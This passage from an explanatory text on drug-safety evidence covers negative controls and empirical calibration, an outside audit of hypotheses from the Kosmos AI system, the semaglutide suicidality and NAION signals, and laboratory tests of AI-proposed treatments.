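In both cases, researchers looked for particular biases they had thought of. Negative controls, the pairs known to have no causal link, can also reveal biases that nobody has thought of. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of a flu vaccination study that used hospital stays for injuries as a negative control. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. The same difference could make the vaccine look more effective against flu than it is.

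A single control is hard to interpret, because it may fail by chance or have a bias of its own. A study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis used a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal as controls, and two of the three had a statistically significant link with multiple sclerosis. It isn't obvious whether a reader should discard the whole study, trust only its largest effects, or attribute the two links to chance.

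Schuemie and colleagues, working in the OMOP project, used dozens of controls instead. They chose three published analyses that they considered good science and repeated each as closely as they could in a different database. One compared liver injury in people taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with liver injury in similar patients. The other two examined the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, one by comparing patients who bled with patients who did not, and the other by comparing each patient's time on the drug with their time off it.

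The team then searched for drugs that don't cause these harms. A drug qualified only if its label did not mention the harm or anything related, a standard reference book did not list it as a cause, and a manual search found no study that identified it as a cause. The search produced 37 drugs that met these criteria for liver injury, 34 of which had enough data to test, and 67 for bleeding, 46 of which had enough data.

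If the usual statistics were reliable, about 5% of these harmless drugs should have had a significant result.

| Analysis | Controls with a significant result | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid design (liver injury) | 17 of 34 (50%) | 2 of 34 |
| Sertraline design, patients compared with others | 33 of 46 (72%) | 5 of 46 |
| Sertraline design, patients compared with themselves | 33 of 46 (72%) | 3 of 46 |

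The six controls most obviously linked to bleeding, drugs that treat ulcers or anaemia, explain little of this. When the researchers removed them from the first bleeding analysis, the average false odds ratio fell only from 2.5 to about 2.1.

### How calibration works

Empirical calibration uses the controls' errors to correct the result that the researchers care about. A calibrated test measures how far an estimate is from the results that the same method gives for harmless drugs, rather than how far it is from no effect, as an ordinary significance test does.

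The researchers take the logarithm of each control's odds ratio, which would be 0 if the method had no bias or random error. They fit a bell curve to these values, allowing for the random error in each, and record its average μ and its standard deviation σ. For a new result with logarithm y and standard error s, they calculate:

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

The ordinary test is the same formula with μ and σ set to 0. As a database grows, s shrinks towards 0 but σ does not, so a calibrated result can't become significant just because the database is large.

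In the first sertraline analysis, the odds ratio was 2.2, so y is 0.79, with a standard error of about 0.07. In the ordinary test, that is 11 standard errors from no effect. But μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35, so the calibrated z is (0.79 − 0.90)/0.36, or about −0.3, and the calibrated p-value was 0.71. The z is negative because sertraline looked slightly less dangerous than the average harmless drug. Sertraline may still cause bleeding, but the analysis could not distinguish it from drugs that don't.

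Isoniazid passed. Its odds ratio was 4.0, so y is 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.20. The controls had a mean of −0.05, so the method was almost unbiased on average, but their standard deviation of 0.54 shows that it could be badly wrong about any one drug. Together, these figures give isoniazid a calibrated z of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.01.

Even small biases matter when a database is large. In the 2026 study *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the typical bias was only about 6% in either direction. Yet 10 of the 22 negative controls passed a significance threshold so strict that fewer than one should have. After calibration, none of the controls passed, and none of the eight skin diseases did either.

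### How many published findings would survive?

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how calibration would change findings in the medical literature. They used a program to extract estimates from the summaries of 4,970 observational studies published over ten years. By the usual test, 82% of the estimates were significant. The researchers then assumed that bias averaged zero across the studies but varied between them with a σ of 0.25, which is less than in any of their three analyses. Under that assumption, 38% of the estimates remained significant, so about 54% of the significant findings lost significance. With a larger bias that the researchers still considered realistic, 14% of all the estimates remained significant.

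They describe the 54% as a minimum, which is too strong because nobody ran negative controls for those 4,970 studies, and the σ of 0.25 is an assumption based on three analyses in two databases. Some designs are much less biased. Losing significance also doesn't make a finding false, since a study can be too biased to detect an effect that exists. The firmer result comes from the direct test, in which half or more of the harmless drugs looked harmful or protective.

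The dabigatran studies show how much a better design can help. In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) repeated both of FDA's comparisons in other insurance databases, using about 50 outcomes that neither drug causes, such as ingrowing toenails. The true ratio for each is 1, so about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should have included 1. In fact, 47% did without adjustment and 88% did when patients were matched.

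Calibration brought these figures to 98% and 94%. It made the unadjusted study's interval for gut bleeding far wider but barely changed the matched study's. A reader could not have told from the original intervals alone that the matched study's deserved much more trust.

Negative controls can't show whether a method would detect a real effect, so the researchers also made artificial positive controls. For example, if patients on dabigatran had 100 ingrowing toenails, adding 100 simulated ones would double the risk. The program gave the extra cases to patients who were likely to have the problem, based on their records. This preserved biases from factors in the records but not from factors missing from them, so this part of the test is somewhat too easy.

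### What if the controls have a different bias?

Calibration assumes that the bias in the pair under test resembles the biases in the controls. In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) argue that nobody knows how often this holds, and they call routine calibration "premature." Doctors may prescribe a new drug to unusual patients and in unusual ways, while the controls are mostly older drugs. Calibration will hide a real harm if the controls have more bias than the new drug, and fail to remove a false one if they have less. In their simulations and in real health records, calibration also made studies considerably more likely to miss true effects.

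Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues reply in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that the simulations were unrealistic. In one, every control had a false odds ratio of about 3 while the drug under test had almost no bias, and a sensible researcher who saw such controls would abandon the method. Real controls err in both directions and by different amounts. They also tested calibration by leaving out one control at a time and correcting it with the others. About 5% of the controls then had significant results, which is the rate expected by chance. For a new drug, they suggest choosing controls that pair the same drug with other outcomes, as with dabigatran and toenails, so that the controls involve the same patients and prescribers.

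They accept that calibration misses real effects, but attribute this to bias in the study being calibrated. In an unadjusted comparison of celecoxib and diclofenac, no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however many patients the database contained. Matching the patients removed most of the bias, and calibration then made real effects only slightly harder to detect.

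This answers the simulations well but only partly answers the objection, because leaving out one control at a time shows only that the controls resemble one another. Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the drug under test resembles the controls.

Dabigatran gives a reason to take this seriously. Under the error model the researchers fitted to their unadjusted rerun, a true ratio of 1 would usually be estimated at between about 0.65 and 1.35. FDA's original unadjusted ratio for gut bleeding was 0.46, although the trials indicated a true ratio above 1. Some of the gap may be due to chance, younger patients or the change of database. But people who started dabigatran also had less history of stomach bleeding, which is a much stronger predictor of future bleeding than of toenail problems.

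The best controls are therefore prone to the same bias as the claim being tested. Schuemie and colleagues note that in a study of diet, the last digit of a person's postcode would be a useless control because it has no bias to reveal. Other foods would probably be good controls. Even with good controls, a calibrated p-value is more useful for screening out claims than for confirming them, because passing rules out the biases that the controls share, but a claim can still have one of its own.

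### A stricter threshold for the hospital's AI system

Negative controls are especially useful for judging a system that nobody understands, because the reviewer only needs to see its results. The hospital group whose AI system reported 657 findings, only 60 of them real, could run the same search on a large set of negative controls and raise the threshold until only 0.5% of them passed. The higher threshold might also lower the system's sensitivity, for example from 60% to 45%.

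| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects reported | 60 | 45 |
| False findings | 597 | about 100 |
| Share of findings that are real | 9% | 31% |

The group loses 15 real effects along with about 500 false ones. That is worthwhile if each finding needs an expensive study, but not if the 15 include a common cause of death.

The 31% depends on having enough controls. With 50 controls, the group could not measure a rate of 1 in 200 directly and would have to trust the tail of a fitted curve. With 1,000, it would set the threshold so that five passed, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The system would make between roughly 30 and 230 false findings, and between 16% and 58% of its findings would be real. If the controls were less biased than the pairs in the real search, that percentage would be lower still.

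### An outside audit of Kosmos

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2025) applied a similar test to Kosmos, the AI system whose developers had asked scientists to rate its statements. The paper examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer, rebuilding each analysis from public data and comparing the result with what randomly chosen genes would give.

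The first hypothesis concerned p53, a protein that helps cells respond to damaged DNA. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before radiation would have a stronger p53 response afterwards. The auditors averaged the activity of the five genes Kosmos had named and compared it with the response of nine genes that p53 controls. They then did the same with 10,000 random sets of five genes.

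The second hypothesis was that the pre-radiation activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells reacted to radiation. OGT was supposed to predict how much less active one group of genes became, and CDO1 how much more active another group became. The auditors compared each of the two genes with 10,000 random genes.

The third was that a score, the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour, would predict how soon the cancer returned after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The auditors tested this on 248 patients and compared the 12 genes with 5,000 random sets of 12, using the concordance index and the hazard ratio. The concordance index is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score.

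| Claim | Result | Random genes or sets that did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Repair genes predict the p53 response | correlation −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts the weakened genes | correlation 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts the strengthened genes | correlation 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| 12 genes predict relapse: concordance index | 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% |
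| 12 genes predict relapse: hazard ratio | 2.46 in the same patients | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that Kosmos had produced one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the 12 genes) and one false claim (about p53). OGT did no better than an ordinary gene. The comparison with random genes was worth making because the hazard ratio for the 12 genes was highly significant by the usual test (p = 0.007), yet more than a third of the random sets had a hazard ratio at least as large.

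The verdict on p53 is too harsh. The data don't support the hypothesis, but with only four cell lines they could hardly have refuted it. Two unrelated rankings of four items will have a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40 three times out of four, and even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

The audit's comparison with random genes may have favored CDO1. If the dataset covered 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would have done as well as CDO1. If Kosmos chose CDO1 by looking for strong correlations in the same data, we would expect its choice to beat most random genes. Kosmos also used published research, which may have given it an independent reason to pick this gene, but the audit didn't test that.

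Breast cancer subtype may also be a confounder. The genes that CDO1 was supposed to predict were typical of one subtype. If CDO1 is also more active in that subtype, its activity could rise and fall with theirs even if it has no influence on the response to radiation. Random genes are a weak control for this because many of them don't vary with subtype. Genes that vary with subtype but have no known role in the response to radiation would be a stricter test.

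The 12-gene result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The auditors apparently did not put the scores on a common scale, so a random set whose score varies very little between patients can have a large hazard ratio per unit even if it predicts poorly. The concordance index doesn't depend on scale, and the 12 genes did well on it. But the auditors tested them on the same patients whose data Kosmos had analysed, which could have inflated the result.

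Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and that their tests can't establish causes. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, because one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. That range includes the 57.9% accuracy rate that scientists gave its interpretations in the developers' test. But one case is enough to show that Kosmos can present a pattern in four cell lines as an interesting discovery.

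## Testing a signal with independent evidence

Negative controls can expose a bad method, but a claim that passes them still needs support from evidence that did not prompt it. Investigators have recently looked for such evidence on two suspected harms of semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Rybelsus for diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. Semaglutide is a GLP-1 drug, meaning that it mimics a gut hormone and lowers blood sugar and appetite. In 2023 regulators received reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking it, and doctors in Boston began to suspect that it could damage the optic nerve. FDA has since found no support for a link to suicidal thoughts, while EMA has accepted that the drug can damage the optic nerve.

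### How the two alarms began

In July 2023, Iceland's medicines agency reported suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug (Hurtado, Robles and colleagues, 2024, *Association of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists with suicidal ideation and self-injury*). EMA opened a review that month because of about 150 such reports (Ueda, 2026, *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*). FDA began its own investigation at the same time.

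The other alarm began in the late summer of 2023, when doctors at Mass Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital, saw three patients in one week with non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION). In NAION, poor blood flow damages the front of the optic nerve and causes permanent loss of sight, usually in one eye. All three were taking semaglutide, according to Mass Eye and Ear's *Prescription Weight Loss Drugs Linked to Blinding Condition* (2024). In Mass General Brigham's *Weight Loss Drugs and Blindness*, Joseph Rizzo, one of the doctors, recalls thinking the first case was purely anecdotal until a trainee mentioned another.

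People therefore raised both alarms, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an algorithm had flagged either first. An algorithm would have had little chance of detecting the NAION signal in British reports, because the UK's Yellow Card scheme had received only three reports of NAION with semaglutide by August 2025. Pharmacies had dispensed about 10.2 million packs in five years, according to MHRA's *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*. If a pack lasts a month, that is about 850,000 person-years of treatment. EMA's later estimate of the risk would imply about 85 extra cases, so either nearly all of them went unreported or the estimate is too high for British patients.

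Denmark received more reports, but the first arrived only in July 2024, the month the Boston hospital announced its findings. By December there were 19. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Suspicion of rare eye condition from Ozempic use to be investigated further* (2024) explains that the agency had not considered the reports and earlier studies strong enough to count as a signal.

### What the WHO database added on suicidal thoughts

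The alarm about suicidal thoughts was raised before the statistical analysis was done. In August 2024, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues published *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*. They found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide in VigiBase, with a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 1.45 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77). The ROR for liraglutide was 1.04, which is not a signal.

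Among reports that also listed an antidepressant, the ROR for semaglutide was 4.45. Without those reports, it was 1.28, and the information component no longer passed its threshold. The researchers suggested that people with depression or anxiety might be more vulnerable to the drug and called for "urgent clarification."

This study was not independent of the alarm. It included reports received up to 30 August 2023, eight weeks after the EMA review began. Its data therefore probably included many of the reports that had prompted the review, along with any that people sent because of the publicity. Consumers had sent nearly half of the semaglutide reports.

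The antidepressant result is also hard to interpret. People who take antidepressants are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts, whatever else they take. The researchers say the comparison was with all medications. If they did not limit the comparison reports to antidepressant users too, depression alone could explain much of the 4.45.

Other results from the same analysis are a further reason for caution. The ROR was 0.16 for suicide attempts and 0.10 for completed suicide. These low values probably reflect the many reports of deliberate overdose with other drugs, since it is implausible that semaglutide prevents nine out of ten suicides. The ROR of 1.45 for suicidal thoughts comes from a comparison with the same database, so it could be distorted too.

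In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study reviews adverse reaction reports for semaglutide and suicide* (2024), Stephen Evans, a drug safety specialist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, called the evidence for a real effect "extremely weak" and warned that media coverage influences such reports. He preferred a study in which semaglutide users had a 73% lower risk of new suicidal thoughts than users of other obesity drugs. That study used a better type of data, but the reduction is so large that differences between the patients probably explain part of it.

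Stephen Burgess, a statistician at Cambridge, raised a different problem. If someone expects weight loss to bring happiness and it doesn't, the disappointment could cause suicidal thoughts. The drug would then have contributed to the harm without any direct effect on the brain, and doctors would need to manage the risk differently.

Another study of spontaneous reports, the 2026 *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, found no excess of suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths with semaglutide in FDA data. More analyses of such reports were unlikely to settle the question.

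### How FDA tested the suicide signal

In January 2024, FDA announced that its review of the case reports had not shown a clear link to suicidal thoughts (FDA, 2024). The reports often contained little information, and such thoughts have many other possible causes. Clinical trials had not shown a link either, but there were so few cases that FDA could not rule out a small risk. It therefore started two larger tests, neither of which relied on spontaneous reports.

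FDA (2026) combined 91 randomised trials, with 60,338 patients on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on a placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis.

The other test used FDA's Sentinel system, in which partner organisations keep their own data and all run the same analysis. As with dabigatran, publicity should distort insurance records much less than it distorts voluntary reports.

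The FDA compared 1,161,983 people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years for GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 for SGLT-2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.08. In January 2026 the FDA concluded that GLP-1 drugs do not increase the risk and asked companies to remove a warning about it from three obesity medicines.

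The two tests support each other well because they have different weaknesses. The main trials of semaglutide for obesity excluded people with recent major depression, severe psychiatric illness or a past suicide attempt, as Schoretsanitis and colleagues point out. Insurance records include such people, but their doctors chose the drugs, so the groups being compared may differ in ways the records don't capture. Both tests could still have missed a harmful effect, but each would have had to miss it for a different reason.

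Some uncertainty remains. Sentinel measured self-harm, and most people who have suicidal thoughts never receive treatment for self-harm. The main comparison covered people with diabetes. For people with obesity alone, FDA only described how often self-harm occurred. The Sentinel analysis also combined all GLP-1 drugs, which could hide an effect specific to semaglutide. The trials recorded suicidal thoughts but contain little evidence about the patients at highest risk.

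FDA's result is good evidence against a large increase in self-harm, but the interval's upper limit of 1.08 doesn't rule out a small one. An 8% increase on 1.22 cases per 1,000 person-years is about one extra case per 10,000 person-years. EMA accepted NAION as a side effect of semaglutide based on an estimate of the same size.

### How the evidence on NAION grew

The Boston doctors followed up their three cases by searching the hospital's records. Among 710 patients with diabetes, those taking semaglutide had 4.28 times the risk of NAION. Among patients with obesity, those taking it had 7.64 times the risk, according to *Beyond efficacy*, a 2026 review. The records presumably included the three patients who had prompted the search, so this was not a fully independent test.

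The hospital also attracts patients who already have eye problems. Nearly 9% of its semaglutide patients with diabetes developed NAION within three years, compared with about 0.07% implied by the rate among such patients in Denmark as a whole. The Boston study justified checking for the signal in other data, but it did not give a reliable estimate of an ordinary patient's risk.

In *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*, Grauslund, Taha and colleagues (2024) used national records to follow all 424,152 Danes with type 2 diabetes. They found 67 cases of this neuropathy in 294,395 person-years after starting semaglutide and 151 in 1,620,725 person-years without it. After adjustment, the risk was 2.19 times as high with semaglutide. Their data ended on 30 June 2024, before the Boston findings became news, so publicity about them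 cannot explain the excess.

A second team compared people starting semaglutide with people starting SGLT-2 inhibitors in Denmark and Norway. In *Use of semaglutide and risk of non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*, Simonsen, Lund and colleagues (2025) found a hazard ratio of 2.81 for semaglutide users and 1.41 extra cases per 10,000 person-years. The Danish Medicines Agency asked EMA's drug-safety committee to assess both studies, and the committee opened a separate review in January 2025.

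EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reported in June that semaglutide roughly doubled the risk of NAION in adults with diabetes, or about one extra case per 10,000 person-years. Denmark had 28 reports by then, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025), but the agency says the register studies prompted it to request the review.

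Later studies have not all agreed. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (Cai, Hribar and colleagues, 2025) used 14 American databases and compared the same patients' time on and off the drug. *New-Onset Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy and Initiators of Semaglutide* (Heberer, Bress and colleagues, 2026) studied US veterans. *Beyond efficacy* also describes a study of people covered by the US military's health system, in which semaglutide appeared to protect against NAION.

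| Study | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grauslund and colleagues | Danes with diabetes, with and without semaglutide | 2.19 (1.54–3.12) |
| Simonsen and colleagues | Danes and Norwegians starting semaglutide or an SGLT-2 inhibitor | 2.81 (1.67–4.75) |
| Cai and colleagues | The same Americans on and off semaglutide | 1.32 (1.14–1.54) |
| Heberer and colleagues | US veterans starting semaglutide or an SGLT-2 inhibitor | 2.33 (1.53–3.54) |
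| US military health system | Semaglutide or drugs outside the GLP-1 class | 0.36 (0.25–0.51) |

The military result differs too much from the others for chance to explain, so at least one of these studies must be biased or have measured something different. Ueda, reviewing the evidence in October 2026, considers it still uncertain whether semaglutide causes NAION. Diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity make people more likely to take semaglutide and also more likely to develop NAION, and studies differ greatly in how well they adjust for this.

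The evidence leans towards a real, modest effect, though that caution is reasonable. Cai and colleagues' comparison is particularly useful because each patient serves as their own control. A crowded optic nerve, which is the strongest risk factor for NAION and is missing from most databases, changes little over time and so can't explain the excess. Worsening diabetes could explain it, since it might lead to both a semaglutide prescription and NAION, but it should then have produced a similar excess for other diabetes drugs. The researchers tested five and found no excess for four of them. The fifth, exenatide, is also a GLP-1 drug, and it had an excess under only one of their two definitions of NAION.

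### Choosing whom to compare

These tests depended on a few choices that also matter when testing claims from AI, such as which comparison group to use. In the Danish study, people who took semaglutide were about ten years younger and had higher blood sugar than those who didn't. Comparing them with people who start another drug at a similar stage of the same disease removes some of these differences. Counting only new users also helps, because people who have taken a drug for years may be the ones who tolerated it well.

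The choice of comparison drug can change the result. In *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*, a Danish study from 2026, GLP-1 users had 0.93 times the risk of people on SGLT-2 inhibitors but 0.58 times the risk of people on DPP-4 inhibitors, a third type of diabetes drug. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that GLP-1 drugs prevent suicide. In Sentinel, the two comparisons gave 0.93 and 0.94, so the comparison drug made little difference.

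Even with a sensible comparison drug, the two groups of patients can differ in ways that need adjustment. Veterans who started semaglutide were five years younger and considerably heavier than those who started SGLT-2 inhibitors. After Heberer and colleagues used statistical weighting to balance the two groups, the hazard ratio rose from 1.84 to 2.33.

### Choosing an outcome that people can measure

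A test also needs a reliably recorded outcome. Cai and colleagues found that when doctors read the files of patients with the diagnosis code for NAION and related conditions, about 40% of the patients did not have NAION. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that without the drug, six of ten coded cases are real. If the drug doubles the real cases to 12 and the number of mistaken ones stays at four, the risk will appear to rise by 60% instead of 100%.

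Cai and colleagues therefore tried a stricter definition that required a second diagnosis within 90 days. This definition missed more true cases but included fewer mistaken ones. The relative risk rose from 1.32 to 1.50, as expected if mistaken diagnoses had been diluting a real effect.

Suicidal thoughts are harder to measure because people often tell nobody. Some trials therefore asked every participant the same questions. *Neuropsychiatric Outcomes Associated with GLP-1 Receptor Agonists in Adults*, a systematic review, reports that in the ordinary side-effect records of liraglutide trials, 0.3% of patients on the drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 0.1% on placebo. When researchers asked everyone directly, the figure for suicidal thoughts was 1.0% in both groups. In three large semaglutide trials, it was 0.4% with the drug and 0.6% with placebo.

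These answers are closer to the original concern than Sentinel's self-harm records are. They also show how a problem can seem more common in one group just because people in that group mention it more often.

### Having enough cases

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. Suppose NAION affects 1 person in 10,000 each year without semaglutide and 2 in 10,000 with it. If researchers gave 50,000 people the drug and 50,000 a placebo for a year, they would expect about ten cases in the drug group and five in the placebo group. An ordinary significance test would detect that difference only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need roughly 220,000 person-years in each group.

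Trials of GLP-1 drugs fall far short of this. Ueda describes a meta-analysis of 69 trials, 64 of which had no cases of NAION. The other five had eight cases with the drugs and four with the comparison treatments. The odds ratio was 1.53, with an interval from 0.53 to 4.44, so the trials are compatible with anything from about half the risk to about four times the risk. Self-harm is about ten times as common as NAION, which is one reason the FDA could reach a firmer answer about it.

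Even large databases can be too small to detect a rare harm. Half of the databases that contributed to Cai and colleagues' comparison would not have shown an increase on their own.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers who choose their methods after seeing the data can search for a result much as an algorithm searches for alerts. In the Danish and Norwegian study, the main hazard ratio was 2.81, but an analysis the team added afterwards gave 6.35. The team labelled the later analysis as an addition, so readers can give it less weight. Without a record of the original plan, a less careful team could have presented 6.35 as its main finding.

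*Medicare Active-Comparator New-User Cohort Study* (Stürmer, 2025), in EMA's public catalogue, sets out such a plan for a new NAION study. It specifies Americans aged 66 or over with type 2 diabetes as the study population and SGLT-2 and DPP-4 inhibitors as the comparison drugs. Once the results appear, anyone will be able to check whether the researchers followed the plan. Heberer and colleagues also made their choices in advance but did not write a separate protocol, so readers have to trust that they did.

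A protocol prevents researchers from picking the best of many results, but a study that follows its protocol exactly can still be confounded if the design is poor.

### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

In the invented example, the hospital group's AI system reported 45 real effects and about 100 false ones under the stricter threshold. The group now tests these findings on a second dataset, in which 80% of the real effects appear again.

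If the second dataset's errors are independent of the first's, perhaps 5% of the false findings will also pass. If both datasets share a bias, for example because doctors in both places give the same drugs to sicker patients, half might pass.

| | Before the second test | Unrelated errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effects | 45 | 36 | 36 |
| False findings | about 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Share of findings that are real | 31% | 88% | 42% |

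The group could truthfully say in both cases that its findings had "replicated in a second dataset," even though nearly nine out of ten would be real in one case and most would be false in the other.

More checks of the same type lower the share of findings that are real. If the group tries a third and a fourth dataset with the same bias, the 50 false findings pass each time, while each test again misses a fifth of the real effects. The 36 real effects fall to about 29 and then 23. After three tests in new data, only 32% of the surviving findings are real, barely more than before the first test. A single test with unrelated errors would have raised the share to 88%.

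The group can use negative controls to estimate how independent its second dataset is. At the original threshold, about 30 of 1,000 controls would have passed the first search by mistake, and the group can test those 30 in the second dataset. If only one or two pass again, the errors are mostly unrelated, but if about 15 do, the datasets probably share a bias.

The NAION studies are not fully independent, because several share data sources. Both register studies that prompted the EMA review used Danish records and must have many patients in common. The separate evidence came from Norway, but its hazard ratio of 7.25 was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.34 to 22.4. Cai and colleagues' databases included veterans' records, which Heberer and colleagues also used. Ueda also lists several studies that used TriNetX, a commercial collection of health records, and reached different conclusions.

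Testing a signal with a different method can therefore help more than adding patients. A randomised trial, a comparison of each patient with themselves and a laboratory experiment can all be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Even after a good second test, the hospital group has a list that people can mostly trust, but it includes only 36 of the 100 real effects in the data.

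### Laboratory tests of treatments that AI proposed

When an AI system proposes a treatment after reading published papers, researchers can test the idea in an experiment instead of searching more records. They give the drug to some cells, leave others untreated and compare the two groups. The result doesn't depend on which patients doctors chose to treat.

Google described one such system in a 2025 paper, *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system proposed three drug targets, and Peltz chose two others himself. His laboratory then tested drugs against all five in small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's targets reduced scarring, while those against Peltz's targets did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, was already sold as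 a cancer treatment. The Stanford team later published the work in *Advanced Science*.

This test was partly independent. A university laboratory ran it, and the drugs could have failed, but Peltz also co-authored Google's paper. The test is weak evidence that the AI chooses targets better than a scientist, because if two successes fell at random among five targets, there would be a 30% chance that both were among the three the AI chose.

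The drugs may not have been much of a discovery either. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. The experiment is still evidence that they affect liver tissue. But if the AI had read about that effect in earlier papers, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the AI can find something new.

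Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, had a less independent test. (FutureHouse later spun out Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos.) In 2025, FutureHouse researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and proposed drugs that might do this. The researchers tested some of the drugs in cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. The most promising was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

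Here the system's developers chose the problem, ran the experiments and reported the outcome. They also tried several drugs and highlighted the best performer, which tends to exaggerate its apparent effect. Another laboratory could check for this by testing ripasudil alone, with its own cells and a plan fixed in advance.

When they published, neither team had tested its drug in patients for the proposed use. Cells that clear more debris may not preserve sight, and liver tissue in a dish can't show what a drug does to the rest of the body. A short experiment would also miss slow harms. In the Danish study, half of the semaglutide users who developed NAION did so more than 22 months after their first prescription.

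## Acting before the answer is known and correcting mistakes

Independent tests take time, and patients keep taking the drug while researchers run them. Nearly two years passed between the first three NAION cases in Boston and EMA's conclusion that semaglutide can cause the condition. Regulators have to choose a response before the results are in. Waiting injures people if the harm is real, but a warning about a harm that isn't real may scare patients away from a treatment they need.

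### When to act

The mildest response is to keep monitoring the reports. A regulator can also list the event as a side effect on the label, write to doctors or advise regular blood tests. The strongest label text in the US is a boxed warning, printed inside a black border at the top of the prescribing information. Beyond that, the regulator can restrict who may receive the drug or take it off the market.

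A measure is worth taking when waiting is expected to do more harm than acting. The regulator should act when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the drug causes the suspected harm, L is the harm the measure would prevent if it does, and C is the harm the measure does by keeping people from a useful drug.

Suppose a million people take a drug that may cause fatal liver failure, and a large study will settle the question in a year. If the drug does cause it, 100 of them will die of it before then.

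| Measure | Deaths prevented if the drug is to blame | Deaths from lost treatment | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label text advising blood tests | 40 | 2 | 5% to 40% |
| Boxed warning | 60 | 10 | 40% to 75% |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 40 | above 75% |

Withdrawal is better than doing nothing once p passes 40%, but at that point the label text is better still. Each measure therefore has to be better than the next milder one. Withdrawal prevents 40 more deaths than the boxed warning if the drug is to blame, but causes 30 more whether or not it is, so p has to exceed 30/40, or 75%.

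These thresholds depend heavily on severity. If the drug might kill 1,000 people, withdrawal is the best choice whenever p is above 7.5%. If it might kill only 10, neither the boxed warning nor withdrawal is ever worthwhile, and the label text is worthwhile only when p is above 50%.

The table also assumes that the regulator can undo its decision after a year. Suppose instead that the company would close its factory, so that a withdrawn drug stayed unavailable for four more years even if the study cleared it. That would add 160 deaths if the drug is harmless and raise the threshold for withdrawal from 75% to 95%. Permanent injuries lower the threshold. A regulator can wait longer when the suspected harm is a rash that clears after the patient stops the drug than when it is blindness.

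Nobody has numbers this good for a real drug. C is especially easy to neglect because spontaneous reports describe harm from taking a medicine, so they miss harm to people who went without a useful one.

### Varenicline and a warning that lasted seven years

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale in 2006, FDA received reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour in people taking it. The reports were hard to interpret because smokers have more mental illness than other people, and giving up nicotine can itself cause irritability and low mood. In July 2009 FDA required a boxed warning for varenicline and bupropion, another drug that smokers use to quit. It also required the manufacturers to run a trial.

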